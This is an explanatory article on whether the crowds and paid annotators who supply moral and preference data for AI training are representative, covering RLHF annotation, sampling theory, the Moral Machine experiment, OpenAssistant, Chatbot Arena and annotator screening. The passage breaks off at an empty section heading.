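# Who answers: how representative are the people behind crowd moral and preference data?

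## How people's answers become training data, and what a representative sample is

Preference data are records of people choosing one option over another, and developers use them to train and test AI systems. A website visitor might choose whom a driverless car should spare in a crash, while a paid worker might choose the better of two chatbot replies. These respondents (anyone whose answer enters the data) come to answer in different ways. The visitor comes across a site and stays to answer, as with the Moral Machine, the best-known online experiment on crash dilemmas. The worker signs up with a company that sells such labour and joins an annotator pool, a group of people whom a developer pays or recruits to judge a model's outputs. Neither of them was chosen at random from the people whom the system will affect. A developer who treats their answers as what "people" want is therefore making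 an inference, and whether it is sound depends on who answered and what the answers are for.

### From a click to a trained model

The worker's click is used in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues but is not yet a chatbot. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this early stage, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by fragments of web text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through RLHF and related training, gave only the name and the dates in office.

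*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the procedure into four steps. The details below come from OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and well-documented case described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

1. People compare outputs. OpenAI's contractors saw between four and nine replies to the same prompt and ranked them. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so a single task could yield a good deal of data.
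2. The developer combines the judgments wherever several people have judged the same replies, for instance by majority vote. OpenAI mostly had nothing to combine, because to save money it had one contractor label each of most comparisons.
3. The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Fitting raises the number for replies that people preferred and lowers it for the ones they passed over.
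4. The developer trains the language model against the reward model. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

The choice of respondents is made in the first step and affects all the later ones, including the fourth, which collects no new answers from them. In that step, InstructGPT was trained on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model's scores replaced the opinions of about 40 contractors on each new reply. These contractors also did the main evaluations of the finished models, so the make-up of the pool affected both what the model learned and how well it was rated.

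Disagreement within the pool is easily lost when people's answers become training data. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, but a comparison with only one label shows no disagreement. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that the usual methods assume everyone's choices reflect a single true reward function, plus some noise. If the choices come from people who want different things, fitting one reward model to all of them combines their views in a way that is hard to inspect.

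People other than the respondents also influence the result. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and used a shared chat room to answer their questions about edge cases. Customers wrote most of the prompts, and OpenAI had admitted most of those customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees.

Since InstructGPT, RLHF has become one part of a longer training process. In Lambert's account of current practice, models are also trained on worked examples of good answers and on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Preference data mainly affect style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so it still matters who made the comparisons. Others have a language model make the comparisons according to principles that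 people have written, so the choice of people matters when the principles are written.

Human comparison is still used, though. In its September 2026 system card for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The card's section on these workers covers their pay and working conditions, but not how many there are, where they live or how the platforms choose them.

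### Populations, frames and samples

Statisticians have debated since the 1890s how a sample can represent a population, and their terms apply to annotators with little change.

The target population is the set of people whose views a developer wants the data to represent. For a chatbot, it might be the users or the adults of one country. Conitzer and colleagues start from a wider group, everyone the system will affect. Statistical methods cannot determine which of these is the right choice. A pool that matches a chatbot's users may represent everyone else poorly.

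A sampling frame is the list or other source from which a researcher draws people. If it misses part of the target population, a bigger sample does not help. *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased samples, repeats the standard example of the *Literary Digest* poll before the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine sampled 10 million people from a skewed frame and got the result wrong. A website open to anyone has no frame. For a hired annotator pool, the frame is in effect the set of workers registered with one or two platforms; OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork and Scale AI.

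Such a website collects a self-selected sample, made up of whoever chose to take part. *Sampling Methods for Political Polling* (2022), from the American pollsters' association AAPOR, warns of bias when the people who take part differ from those who do not. Paid respondents can be self-selected too. Survey companies recruit people on the web for "opt-in panels" by offering rewards for joining, and those who accept answer repeated surveys. Bailey and Brick (2024), in *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys*, note that people without internet access have no chance of joining. About 5 percent of US adults do not use the internet, and many more would never sign up for a panel.

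In a probability sample, people are selected at random rather than by their own choice or an interviewer's, and every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. These chances need not be equal. Because the rates are known, a researcher can sample a small minority at four times the usual rate and then give each of its members a quarter of the usual weight.

People selected at random can still refuse to answer, so Bailey and Brick distinguish random contact from a random sample. Well-known political polls in the United States often get an answer from 1 or 2 percent of the people they try to reach. The Pew Research Center, a high-quality polling organisation, contacted people at random for one poll, but the share of young respondents was 10 percentage points too low and the share with postgraduate degrees was 12 points too high. Bailey and Brick still prefer random contact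 to an opt-in panel because, they argue, it limits the distortion even when it cannot prevent it.

A quota sample fills targets, such as a set number of women under 45 and of men over 65, with any willing people who fit. Market researchers have long worked this way, according to IASS (2014), the international association of survey statisticians. A quota sample can look just like a stratified random sample, in which the researcher divides the population into groups and draws at random within each. But quotas on an opt-in panel control only how many young women take part, and the women decide for themselves whether to be among them. Quotas also rely on what panel members report about themselves in return for a reward. Bailey and Brick cite a follow-up study of one such panel in which more than 5 percent of respondents claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine.

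"Representative" is used loosely. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find it used for a typical case, a miniature of the whole, broad coverage and general trustworthiness. They also trace a shift in 1934, when the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word to the sampling method instead of the sample. A lopsided sample could then count as the product of a representative method if the researcher knew the chances of selection and could correct for them. The most useful working definition is a narrower one, in which a researcher has drawn or balanced a representative sample so that stated characteristics match the target population. A sample is representative only on particular characteristics, and a claim that doesn't name them is hard to check.

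### One town, two pools

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 800 speak the majority language at home, 150 speak a second language and 50 speak a third. A developer wants to know whether the town's adults think a chatbot should give its own opinion when someone asks it about politics. The developer hires 90 annotators, 30 from each language group.

This pool is diverse in Coyne's sense, since it contains a wide range of relevant differences, but it is not representative, because its proportions are very different from the town's. Speakers of the third language are 5 percent of the town and a third of the pool, and the two minorities together could outvote the majority by 60 to 30. The developer may still have good reason to want such a pool, because 30 speakers of the third language are more likely to notice an insult in that language than the four or five in a proportional pool of 90.

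Suppose the developer instead uses an opt-in panel with quotas. Women under 45, women 45 and over, men under 45, and men 45 and over each make up a quarter of the town, so the developer recruits 40 people from each group. The sample matches the town exactly on age and sex. But one in five adults in the town uses a chatbot daily, compared with three in four panel members in every group. Suppose also that, in both the town and the panel, 80 percent of daily users and 30 percent of everyone else answer yes to the question.

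| | Town (1,000 adults) | Panel (160 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four age-and-sex groups | 25% | 25% |
| Daily chatbot users | 20% | 75% |
| Answer yes | 40% | 67.5% |

A view held by a minority of the town appears in the panel's results as a two-thirds majority. Checking the panel's age or sex would not reveal the error, and recruiting another thousand people from the same panel would only make the wrong figure look more precise.

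According to Bailey and Brick, a sample balanced on demographics gives accurate results if, within each demographic group, the people who answer think like the people who do not. That condition fails here. Balancing a sample on one trait to measure another also assumes that the two are correlated, which Chasalow and Levy illustrate with a textbook example. People chosen because their left arms are of average length would give a good estimate of average right arm length, because the two lengths are closely correlated. In applied work the correlations are often weaker. Quotas for age and sex make a sample representative on opinion only to the extent that age and sex correlate with opinion, and in this town they do not correlate at all with opinion on this question.

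The developer could fix this fault by adding a quota for daily chatbot use once it noticed the problem, but there would always be another characteristic that needed a quota. Anders Nicolai Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, compared a good sample to a small barrel containing the same mixture as a large one, so that a scoop from any part of either would be the same. Chasalow and Levy show why no sample of people can meet that standard. It would have to match the population on every characteristic and every combination of characteristics, including those nobody has thought to measure, so someone has to decide which ones count.

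### What the answers are for

That decision depends on what the developer wants from the answers. Coyne separates three roles an annotator's judgment can play, and each calls for a different pool of annotators.

In the role of *extension*, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. For example, a company that has settled on a neutral tone for its chatbot might ask annotators to mark which of two replies has that tone. The annotators should be people who decide as the designers would, and they don't need to resemble the public. The designers can overrule them freely and drop those who diverge too often.

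An answer serves as *evidence* when the designers learn something from it that they didn't already know. If it concerns a fact, such as whether a reply gives the correct dose of a medicine, the pool needs people with the relevant knowledge. When the factual question is whether an output could do harm, Coyne argues for diversity rather than proportion, because people in different situations notice different harms. If the answer concerns what a community thinks, such as whether people find it offensive when a chatbot reproduces the offensive words of a popular song, the pool is usually a representative one, though a few people who can judge their neighbours' views very accurately could in principle be enough.

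An answer with *authority* helps decide the matter, and the designers have reason to act on it even where they disagree. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He compares the pool of people who answer such questions to a small legislature. Its members would have to be a random or representative selection of the population, and the designers would have to agree to let them decide.

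A pool of people can suit one role and fail at another, as Chasalow and Levy show with an example from American farm statistics. From 1862 a farming magazine, and soon afterwards the US Department of Agriculture, gathered crop estimates from volunteers across the country. Readers were to choose a man in each town who was better than his neighbours at judging the local harvest. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, officials began asking farmers only about their own farms. The reporters' skill then became a problem, because a sample of unusually able farmers gives a poor picture of ordinary farms. The department eventually adopted probability sampling, but then had the new problem that farmers selected by chance could decline to reply.

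The annotators' role also changes what their disagreement means. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer one reply. If they are extending the designers' judgment, the other 40 are probably mistaken, and a majority vote removes their errors from the data. If they are evidence of what a community thinks, the 60–40 split is the finding, and a majority vote discards it. Dismissing annotators who disagree with the designers makes sense in the first case but makes the sample less representative in the second.

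The record of a click does not show which role the person was answering in. The wording of the question can make the role plain. Coyne contrasts asking which reply best fits company policy with asking whether most people would find a reply offensive, or whether the system should be able to produce it at all. Often the wording does not help. OpenAI told its InstructGPT contractors to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a contractor could reasonably have taken that as a request for the company's standard, the community's standard or a personal opinion. Similarly, when a visitor chooses whom the car should spare, the click might count as one answer in a survey of moral opinion or as one vote on how cars should behave.

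## The case for a large open crowd: the Moral Machine

Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions on the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas, as Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). A typical survey tests one or two moral preferences at a time, such as whether to save more lives or younger ones. The team wanted to test nine together, which produces millions of possible crashes, and to compare countries. They concluded that conventional data collection could not supply enough answers, so they built a game people would want to play.

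### How the site worked

The site opened in English in June 2016, and the team added nine more languages between November 2016 and March 2017. A visitor saw drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby in a stroller, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. The question was "What should the self-driving car do?", and the visitor could answer only by choosing one of the two outcomes.

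Each session had 13 of these dilemmas. Twelve tested six attributes of the characters, with two dilemmas for each: age, gender, fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and number. The thirteenth was entirely random. Three other attributes also varied at random: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether a group was inside the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The design allows about 26 million dilemmas, so a visitor was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

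At the end of a session, visitors saw a summary that showed which character they had spared most often and how their priorities compared with the average of other users. They could share this summary with their social network, which gave them a reason to pass the site on, and nobody controlled whom it reached.

The article's data run to 20 December 2017, by which time 2.3 million people had taken part, according to the *Reporting Summary* published with it (Rahwan, 2018). They made about 17 decisions each on average, but visitors could play as many sessions as they liked, so people who played more count for more in the full data. When the team analysed only each user's first complete session, the nine results had the same direction and order.

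### What the age result means

The team summarised the answers with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the change in the probability that respondents spare a character when one attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes.

For age, the calculation starts from the dilemmas that set younger characters against the same number of older ones. The team worked out how often respondents spared the younger group, how often they spared the older group, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The result was 0.49. Every choice spares exactly one of the two groups, so the two shares must add up to 1, and they can be recovered from the difference:

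share sparing the younger group − share sparing the older group = 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents spared the younger group about three times in four, which is an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of about 0.5. An AMCE of 0 would mean an even split, and 1 would mean that they spared the younger group every time. The preference for letting the car stay on course had an AMCE of only 0.06, a split of 53 to 47.

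The team can attribute the 0.49 to age because the scenarios were randomised. Whether the younger group was in the car or on the road, and whether it was crossing on a red light, varied at random, so these features can't explain why respondents favoured it.

But the size of the figure depends partly on the design, because younger characters always faced older ones in these dilemmas. Awad and colleagues expect the effect would halve if they gave equal weight to dilemmas with similar characters on both sides. The average also doesn't show how the preference is distributed across people. An AMCE of 0.49 could come from a population in which everyone spares the young three times in four, or from one in which three-quarters of people always do and the rest never do.

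The standard error on the age result is 0.0008. It measures the uncertainty from having a limited number of answers, which is very small with tens of millions of them. It does not include any error from who visited the site.

### Who visited

For most visitors, the only personal detail in the data is an approximate location, which the team inferred from the visitor's internet address. Four months after the site opened, the team added an optional survey on age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. Visitors reached it only after finishing a session. Rahwan reports demographic information for about 586,000 users, a quarter of the total. Of these, 27 percent were female and 2 percent fell under "others".

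The main article's analysis of six personal traits uses 492,921 survey takers. Most were male, had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) found that a majority of the 463,675 users in their survey records were under 30.

The other three-quarters of participants didn't fill in the survey about themselves. The team compared the decisions of those who did with the full data, and the results agreed in direction and roughly in size. This makes it less likely that the two groups were very different. But everyone in the comparison had visited the site, so it can't show whether visitors differ from other people.

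Countries are very unevenly represented too. Awad and colleagues give separate results for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The smallest of these samples had 101 people and the largest had 448,125, nearly a fifth of all participants. The worldwide averages therefore depend on where the site was popular. The team considered weighting all countries equally, which would count Luxembourg as heavily as China, and weighting them by population, which would let a few large countries dominate. They left the data unweighted and acknowledged that all three choices could be criticized.

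### The team's defence of the sample

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is self-selected. Their main defence is that recruiting nationally representative samples in hundreds of countries would be extremely difficult, and testing nine factors in each would be close to impossible.

This argument is more convincing about recruitment than about sample size. The team published results for a country with 101 respondents. If each of those people finished one session, they made about 200 decisions on age, which gives a margin of error of very roughly 0.12 either way on an AMCE of 0.49. That is enough to tell a strong preference from none. A few hundred respondents per country would give a more precise estimate. Testing nine attributes doesn't raise the number needed by much, because an AMCE averages over the other attributes, so respondents don't have to see every possible crash.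 Recruiting a few hundred people in each of 130 countries without relying on volunteers is harder, and here the team has a point. They also note that their sample is less biased than much of the data in psychology and behavioural economics, which usually come from laboratory, online and field experiments.

Another argument is that the results fit what researchers already know about the countries. Awad and colleagues compared each country's cultural distance from the United States with the distance between its Moral Machine answers and the American ones. The cultural distances were based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. Across 72 countries, the rank correlation was 0.49. The countries also fell into three clusters that broadly follow geography and culture. The team calls these patterns "good signals about the reliability of our data".

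They are good evidence that the answers are more than noise, since random clicking or widespread misunderstanding of the pictures would be unlikely to reproduce a cultural map. But the correlation tests only differences between countries, so the averages could still be wrong. If the site's visitors in every country favoured the young by 0.10 more than their compatriots did, every national AMCE for age would be 0.10 too high. That error would cancel out of the gap between each country and the United States, so the correlation would still be 0.49.

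The skew probably also varies by country. The site's text was only in English for the first months, and the team says that translation brought in more representative samples from countries where English is not the main language. Visitors from a country where few people read English may have been less typical of its population than Canadian visitors were of Canada's. Some of the difference between two countries' answers could therefore come from the kind of people who visited.

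The team also re-weighted its American respondents to match census figures, and most results changed little. It found that no demographic group reversed any of the nine preferences. The team still warns policymakers not to treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences", since the samples may not be representative. It adds that public preferences, however well measured, should not necessarily be the main basis for ethical policy.

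### Early adopters and pedestrians

As a final defence, Awad and colleagues suggest that their sample is close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars and likely to buy them early. In their supplementary material, they go further and treat the respondents as representative of this "population of interest". They say these people are the most likely to have formed an opinion about the technology and the most likely to adopt it.

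If the sample matches early buyers, it is useful to a manufacturer. A company that wants to know whether its first customers will accept a car that puts pedestrians' safety ahead of their own should ask likely customers, and a sample of the whole public would include many people who will never buy one. But nobody checked whether the sample matches. The team concedes that treating it as representative of early buyers means accepting that 28 percent of those buyers are female, and that this is hard to verify.

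The argument has a bigger problem when the question is how cars ought to behave. Early adopters choose to ride in the cars and benefit from them, but the cars may also kill pedestrians and passengers in other vehicles who made no such choice. Children don't buy cars either, yet they appear in the dilemmas as possible victims. The elderly characters on the crossing could be 80, but the team's analysis of respondents' ages covers only people between 15 and 75.

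One of the nine attributes sets passengers against pedestrians, which is close to setting adopters against bystanders. Respondents weakly preferred to spare pedestrians. This was the only result that was not stable when the team re-weighted the American data, so the makeup of the crowd mattered most on a question where riders and bystanders have opposing interests. Under the rules for automated driving that a German government commission issued in 2017, which Awad and colleagues quote, people who create a risk by travelling may not sacrifice others who had no part in creating it. On that view, even accurate data on the preferences of likely passengers doesn't settle what a car may do to people outside it.

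The article's introduction gives another reason for doubt. Awad and colleagues write that both consumers, who have to switch to these vehicles, and the wider public, who have to accept them on the roads, need to understand the ethical principles in them. A sample of early adopters can inform a company about consumers, but the wider public includes nearly everyone.

### From survey answers to votes

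The Moral Machine team described its site as a way to start a global conversation. Some of its members also worked on a project that treated visitors' responses as votes. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to build a system that could choose between crash outcomes on the visitors' behalf. They intended it for cases where every technical way of avoiding the crash had failed and the law gave no answer.

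The system works in four steps.

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The Moral Machine had already done this part, with about 14 comparisons per voter.
2. The researchers fit a small model to each voter. They describe an outcome by 23 features, such as how many girls or male athletes are involved and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The voter's model has one weight for each feature. Multiplying the features by the weights and adding up gives the outcome a score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely the voter is to choose the higher one.
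3. They average the weights of all 1.3 million voters to get a single summary model.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, it computes the score of each outcome under the summary model and takes the highest.

The researchers proved that averaging is a less arbitrary way to hold an election than it may seem. Many familiar voting rules treat all voters alike, treat all options alike, and never make a winning option lose because it has gained support. Under the summary model, the highest-scoring outcome would win under every such rule, possibly in a tie. The designers' choice among these rules therefore makes little difference, and the result depends heavily on who the voters are.

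The third step shows how. An average over all voters is the same as an average over groups in which each group counts in proportion to its size. If these voters had the same gender mix as the people who later appeared in the survey data, the summary model would be:

summary weights = 0.71 × men's average + 0.27 × women's average + 0.02 × others' average

Men have more than twice the influence of women over what the car does because each visitor gets one equal vote and most visitors are men. Nobody chose this weighting, or the ones that arise in the same way for countries, age groups and any other division.

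Noothigattu and colleagues report 98.2 percent accuracy on choices between two outcomes, which is how often the summary model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual voters' models. The figure doesn't measure agreement with the wishes of the 1.3 million people themselves, which the researchers couldn't observe, or with those of people who never visited the site. The individual models were probably rough, since each was fitted to about 14 answers, with 23 features. In the researchers' simulation with ten features, 30 comparisons per voter gave the right collective choice 84.3 percent of the time.

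Their discussion of limitations covers poorly informed voters, the small number of answers from each and the choice of features, but not who the voters were. But the paper also describes a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, in which some of the same researchers applied the method to deciding which organisations should receive donated food. The voters there were a few dozen people with a stake in the outcome: representatives of donors and recipients, volunteer drivers and the charity's staff. Many answered as many as 100 comparisons, and their models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. The voting method works with both a small, chosen electorate and a vast, open one, and in Pittsburgh the researchers could say why these people had a vote.

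In Coyne's terms, the visitors' answers had moved from evidence to authority. A better survey can correct a biased survey's wrong description, but if a car acts on the biased survey's answers, the bias affects how it treats people.

### The visitors as a standard for language models

Researchers now use the data mainly to evaluate language models. They turn the dilemmas into text, have a model choose, calculate its nine AMCEs and compare them with the human ones. The usual measure of distance is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences, so a model that matched the human averages exactly would score 0.

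Kim and colleagues ran 10,000 dilemmas through three models that are now old. GPT-4o came closest to the human averages, at a distance of 0.85, followed by GPT-3.5 at 1.02 and Llama 2 at 1.23. They also told the models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a woman or a conservative, and compared the answers with those of the matching human group. Switching GPT-4o from a conservative to a progressive persona shifted its answers by 0.48, whereas conservative and progressive humans answered much alike. Matching by group is better than using one worldwide average, but the women in the comparison, for example, are still only those who visited the site and filled in its survey.

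Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations of language models with 270 million to 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models gave answers closer to the human averages, and a tenfold increase in size cut the distance by about 21 percent. Takemoto describes a smaller distance as better alignment with human moral preferences, but the result shows only that larger models answer more like the average visitor to one website in 2016 and 2017.

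A model closer to the human standard may not be better. The German rules forbid distinctions by personal features such as age. A model that followed them would have an AMCE of 0 for age, so it would be at least 0.49 from the human standard even if it agreed with the visitors on everything else. By this measure, it would be less aligned than a model that favoured the young.

Other researchers have used the data in similar ways. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares specially trained models with the aggregate human judgments. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the national results as the standard for robots run by language models. Japan's AMCE for sparing the larger group, for instance, is 0.374, the lowest of the 130 countries though still a clear preference. A national standard accounts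 for differences between cultures, but it relies more on each national sample, some of which contain little more than a hundred self-selected people. Awad and colleagues' warning to policymakers applies equally to anyone who tests a robot against these figures.

### Volunteers and voters for chatbots

Open crowds have also judged chatbots. OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to create free training data for a chatbot, and Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, is a website where visitors compare models. These two crowds and the Moral Machine's differ a good deal in how much is known about their members.

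| | Moral Machine | OpenAssistant | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 2.3 million by December 2017 | More than 13,500 by April 2023 | About 90,000 by January 2024 |
| People with known demographics | About 586,000 | 270 | None in the public vote log |
| What is known | 27% female; mostly in their 20s and 30s | 89.1% male; median age 26 | 77% of conversations in English |
| What they judged | Crash outcomes set by the researchers | Replies written by other volunteers | Models' replies to their own questions |

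*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how volunteers wrote questions and the replies a chatbot ought to give, and ranked one another's replies. They earned points and places on a leaderboard. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, free for anyone to use at a time when companies kept most such data to themselves. This is a strong argument for an open crowd, because researchers without a large budget could not have paid for the same work.

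The crowd came from wherever the project had publicity. English dominated because OpenAssistant grew out of an English-speaking community of machine-learning enthusiasts. Spanish was also common because well-known people in Spanish-language machine learning promoted the project. The figures on gender and age come from a survey that was announced on the project's Discord chat server and answered by about 2 percent of the volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues point out that this method favours people who were active on the server at the time. They also found that a small number of users contributed a large share of the data, and warn that the dataset probably over-represents those users' values and interests.

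The lopsidedness may matter less here than it does for the Moral Machine, because the volunteers were instructed to rank replies by accuracy, helpfulness and adherence to the project's rules, not by personal beliefs. This is close to what Coyne calls extension, where respondents apply someone else's standard. A young man can judge whether a reply answers the question as well as anyone else can. But the rules couldn't cover every case, and no ranking guideline could balance the topics the volunteers chose to ask about. Kilcher and colleagues expected the data to reflect the contributors' values, and recommended their models for academic research only.

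Chatbot Arena gives its visitors more freedom. A visitor types any question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, or for "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site then reveals the models' names, and the votes feed a public ranking that leading developers cite. The founders argue that this yields fresh, varied questions that resemble real use, and they found that the crowd's votes agreed well with expert raters' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had attracted millions of participants and more than 3 million votes.

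Very little is on record about who votes on the Arena. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) notes that no study had examined the incentives or behaviour of an average user on such a platform. It also reports that if 10 percent of votes came from people who didn't care about the answer, two of the three models it examined could move five places in the ranking. The public log of votes from April 2023 to August 2024 lists the models, the verdict, the time, the language and some features of the question. It identifies voters by a code derived from their network address and has no field for age, sex or country. Researchers therefore can't use the log to see whether most voters were men and try to adjust for it, as they can with the Moral Machine, whose respondents mostly were.

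The log makes it possible to follow the same voters over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, selected 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues found a similar rise within individual voters, so sceptics replacing early enthusiasts probably doesn't explain the whole trend. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Voters' preferences between the two models showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. The Moral Machine also collected choices between two options, so this result gives no particular reason to think that its answers are out of date. But the rise in "both are bad" verdicts shows that a crowd's judgment of what is acceptable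 can change within months, even when the same people are judging.

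## The case for hired and screened annotators

A developer that pays annotators can tell them what to look for, test whether they find it and stop employing those who don't. The Moral Machine's designers could do none of this with their visitors. Supporters of hired pools see annotators as people who apply a written standard to thousands of replies, much as examiners apply a marking scheme to exam scripts. On this view, annotators, like examiners, need to know the subject and reach the same judgment on the same work, but they don't need to resemble the population.

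### What a written standard can do

The argument is strongest when annotators apply a specific standard. Coyne describes a 2022 project at DeepMind in which annotators judged whether a reply broke a rule, such as a ban on offering financial advice. People with very different politics can agree on whether a reply recommends buying a share. Surveying a representative sample of the public would cost more, and the answers would probably be less consistent because many respondents would not have studied the rule.

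A standard can also require annotators to set their own priorities aside. OpenAI told the contractors labelling InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The company changed its request, presumably without any change in the contractors' own values. Coyne argues that if annotators are extending the designers' judgment in this way, worries about whether they are representative are misplaced.

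OpenAI also had some evidence that it mattered little which contractors it hired. A second group, who had taken no screening test and produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original contractors did. In another test, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the answers of four groups and used the models to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for contractors whose answers had been used in training.

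These results suggest that replacing one OpenAI contractor with another would have made little difference. They don't show the same for replacing the contractors with a cross-section of the public, since the second group came from the same vendors as the first. Differences in taste were also unlikely to show up in a comparison with GPT-3 this easy, where the original contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85 percent of the time.

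Annotators with a looser standard can disagree a good deal. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic paid workers to red team its chatbots, which meant trying to make them say something bad. The workers also chose the more harmful of two replies, using their own definition of "harmful". Three reviewers then read a sample of the conversations and rated how successful each attack had been. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point rating to success or failure. A supporter of written standards could cite this as a reason to define the terms first, although the study didn't test whether a definition would have helped.

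### How screening works and whom it removes

OpenAI's screening is unusually well documented. Candidates went through four checks.

1. They flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, including sexual, violent, judgmental and political material. The researchers had labelled the same text and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. They ranked several replies to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
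3. They wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers scored these from 1 to 7.
4. They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The company had soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on the first two checks and a score of 6 on the third, and made the final choice subjectively.

The first two checks measure skill and shared values in a single score, so the developer can't tell the two apart. For example, a test might have 100 comparisons, of which 70 have a clear answer and 30 depend on values. A careful candidate who shares the researchers' values might match them on 63 of the clear cases and 27 of the others, scoring 90. A less careful candidate with the same values might match them on 56 and 27, scoring 83. A third candidate, as careful as the first but with different values, might match them on 63 and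 6, scoring 69. With a cutoff of 75, the developer would hire the second candidate and reject the third, even though the third is more careful.

The result depends largely on which comparisons the test includes. If only 10 of the 100 comparisons depended on values, the third candidate would score about 83 and pass. OpenAI's check on sensitive speech deliberately included political and judgmental text, where values are most likely to affect the answer.

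The fourth check was meant to build a team that could collectively recognise offence to many groups. For legal reasons, Ouyang and colleagues couldn't hire people by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates what they felt comfortable judging. This is a weak substitute, because a confident candidate may know less about a group than a modest one who belongs to it.

The screened annotators agreed with one another less than a second, unscreened group of contractors did, at 72.6 percent compared with 77.3 percent. If screening had produced a like-minded team, its members should have agreed more. Selecting people for agreement with researchers therefore doesn't guarantee that they will agree with each other. The two groups may have judged different material, though, so this doesn't prove that screening left the range of views intact.

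Anthropic's early method was looser. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) began with American workers who held the "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. About 20 of them had produced roughly 80 percent of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations with the model and kept the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They added people from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and checked them similarly. They banned a few workers for very poor data but did not filter anyone on agreement. They later measured agreement between workers and researchers at about 63 percent.

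They had considered the standard approach, in which researchers prepare a set of "golden" labels and check annotators against it and against one another, but it suited open-ended conversation badly. Workers who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores because it was harder to tell which reply was better. A developer that removes the annotators who disagree most can therefore lose people with minority views and people who bring in the hardest cases, along with careless workers.

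Anthropic's choices narrowed its pool in other ways. The researchers tried international MTurk workers and judged their data to be considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. The "select" group that they worked with regularly was also much younger than the general group, with 11 percent of survey respondents aged 45 or older, compared with 39 percent. About half of the select workers came through Upwork, which may explain some of the age gap.

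Developers filter answers as well as people. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons where a worker expressed only the weakest preference, and OpenAI dropped ties. This makes sense for training, because a reward model learns little from a tie about which reply is better, but it also removes evidence that some people had no clear preference.

### The early pools

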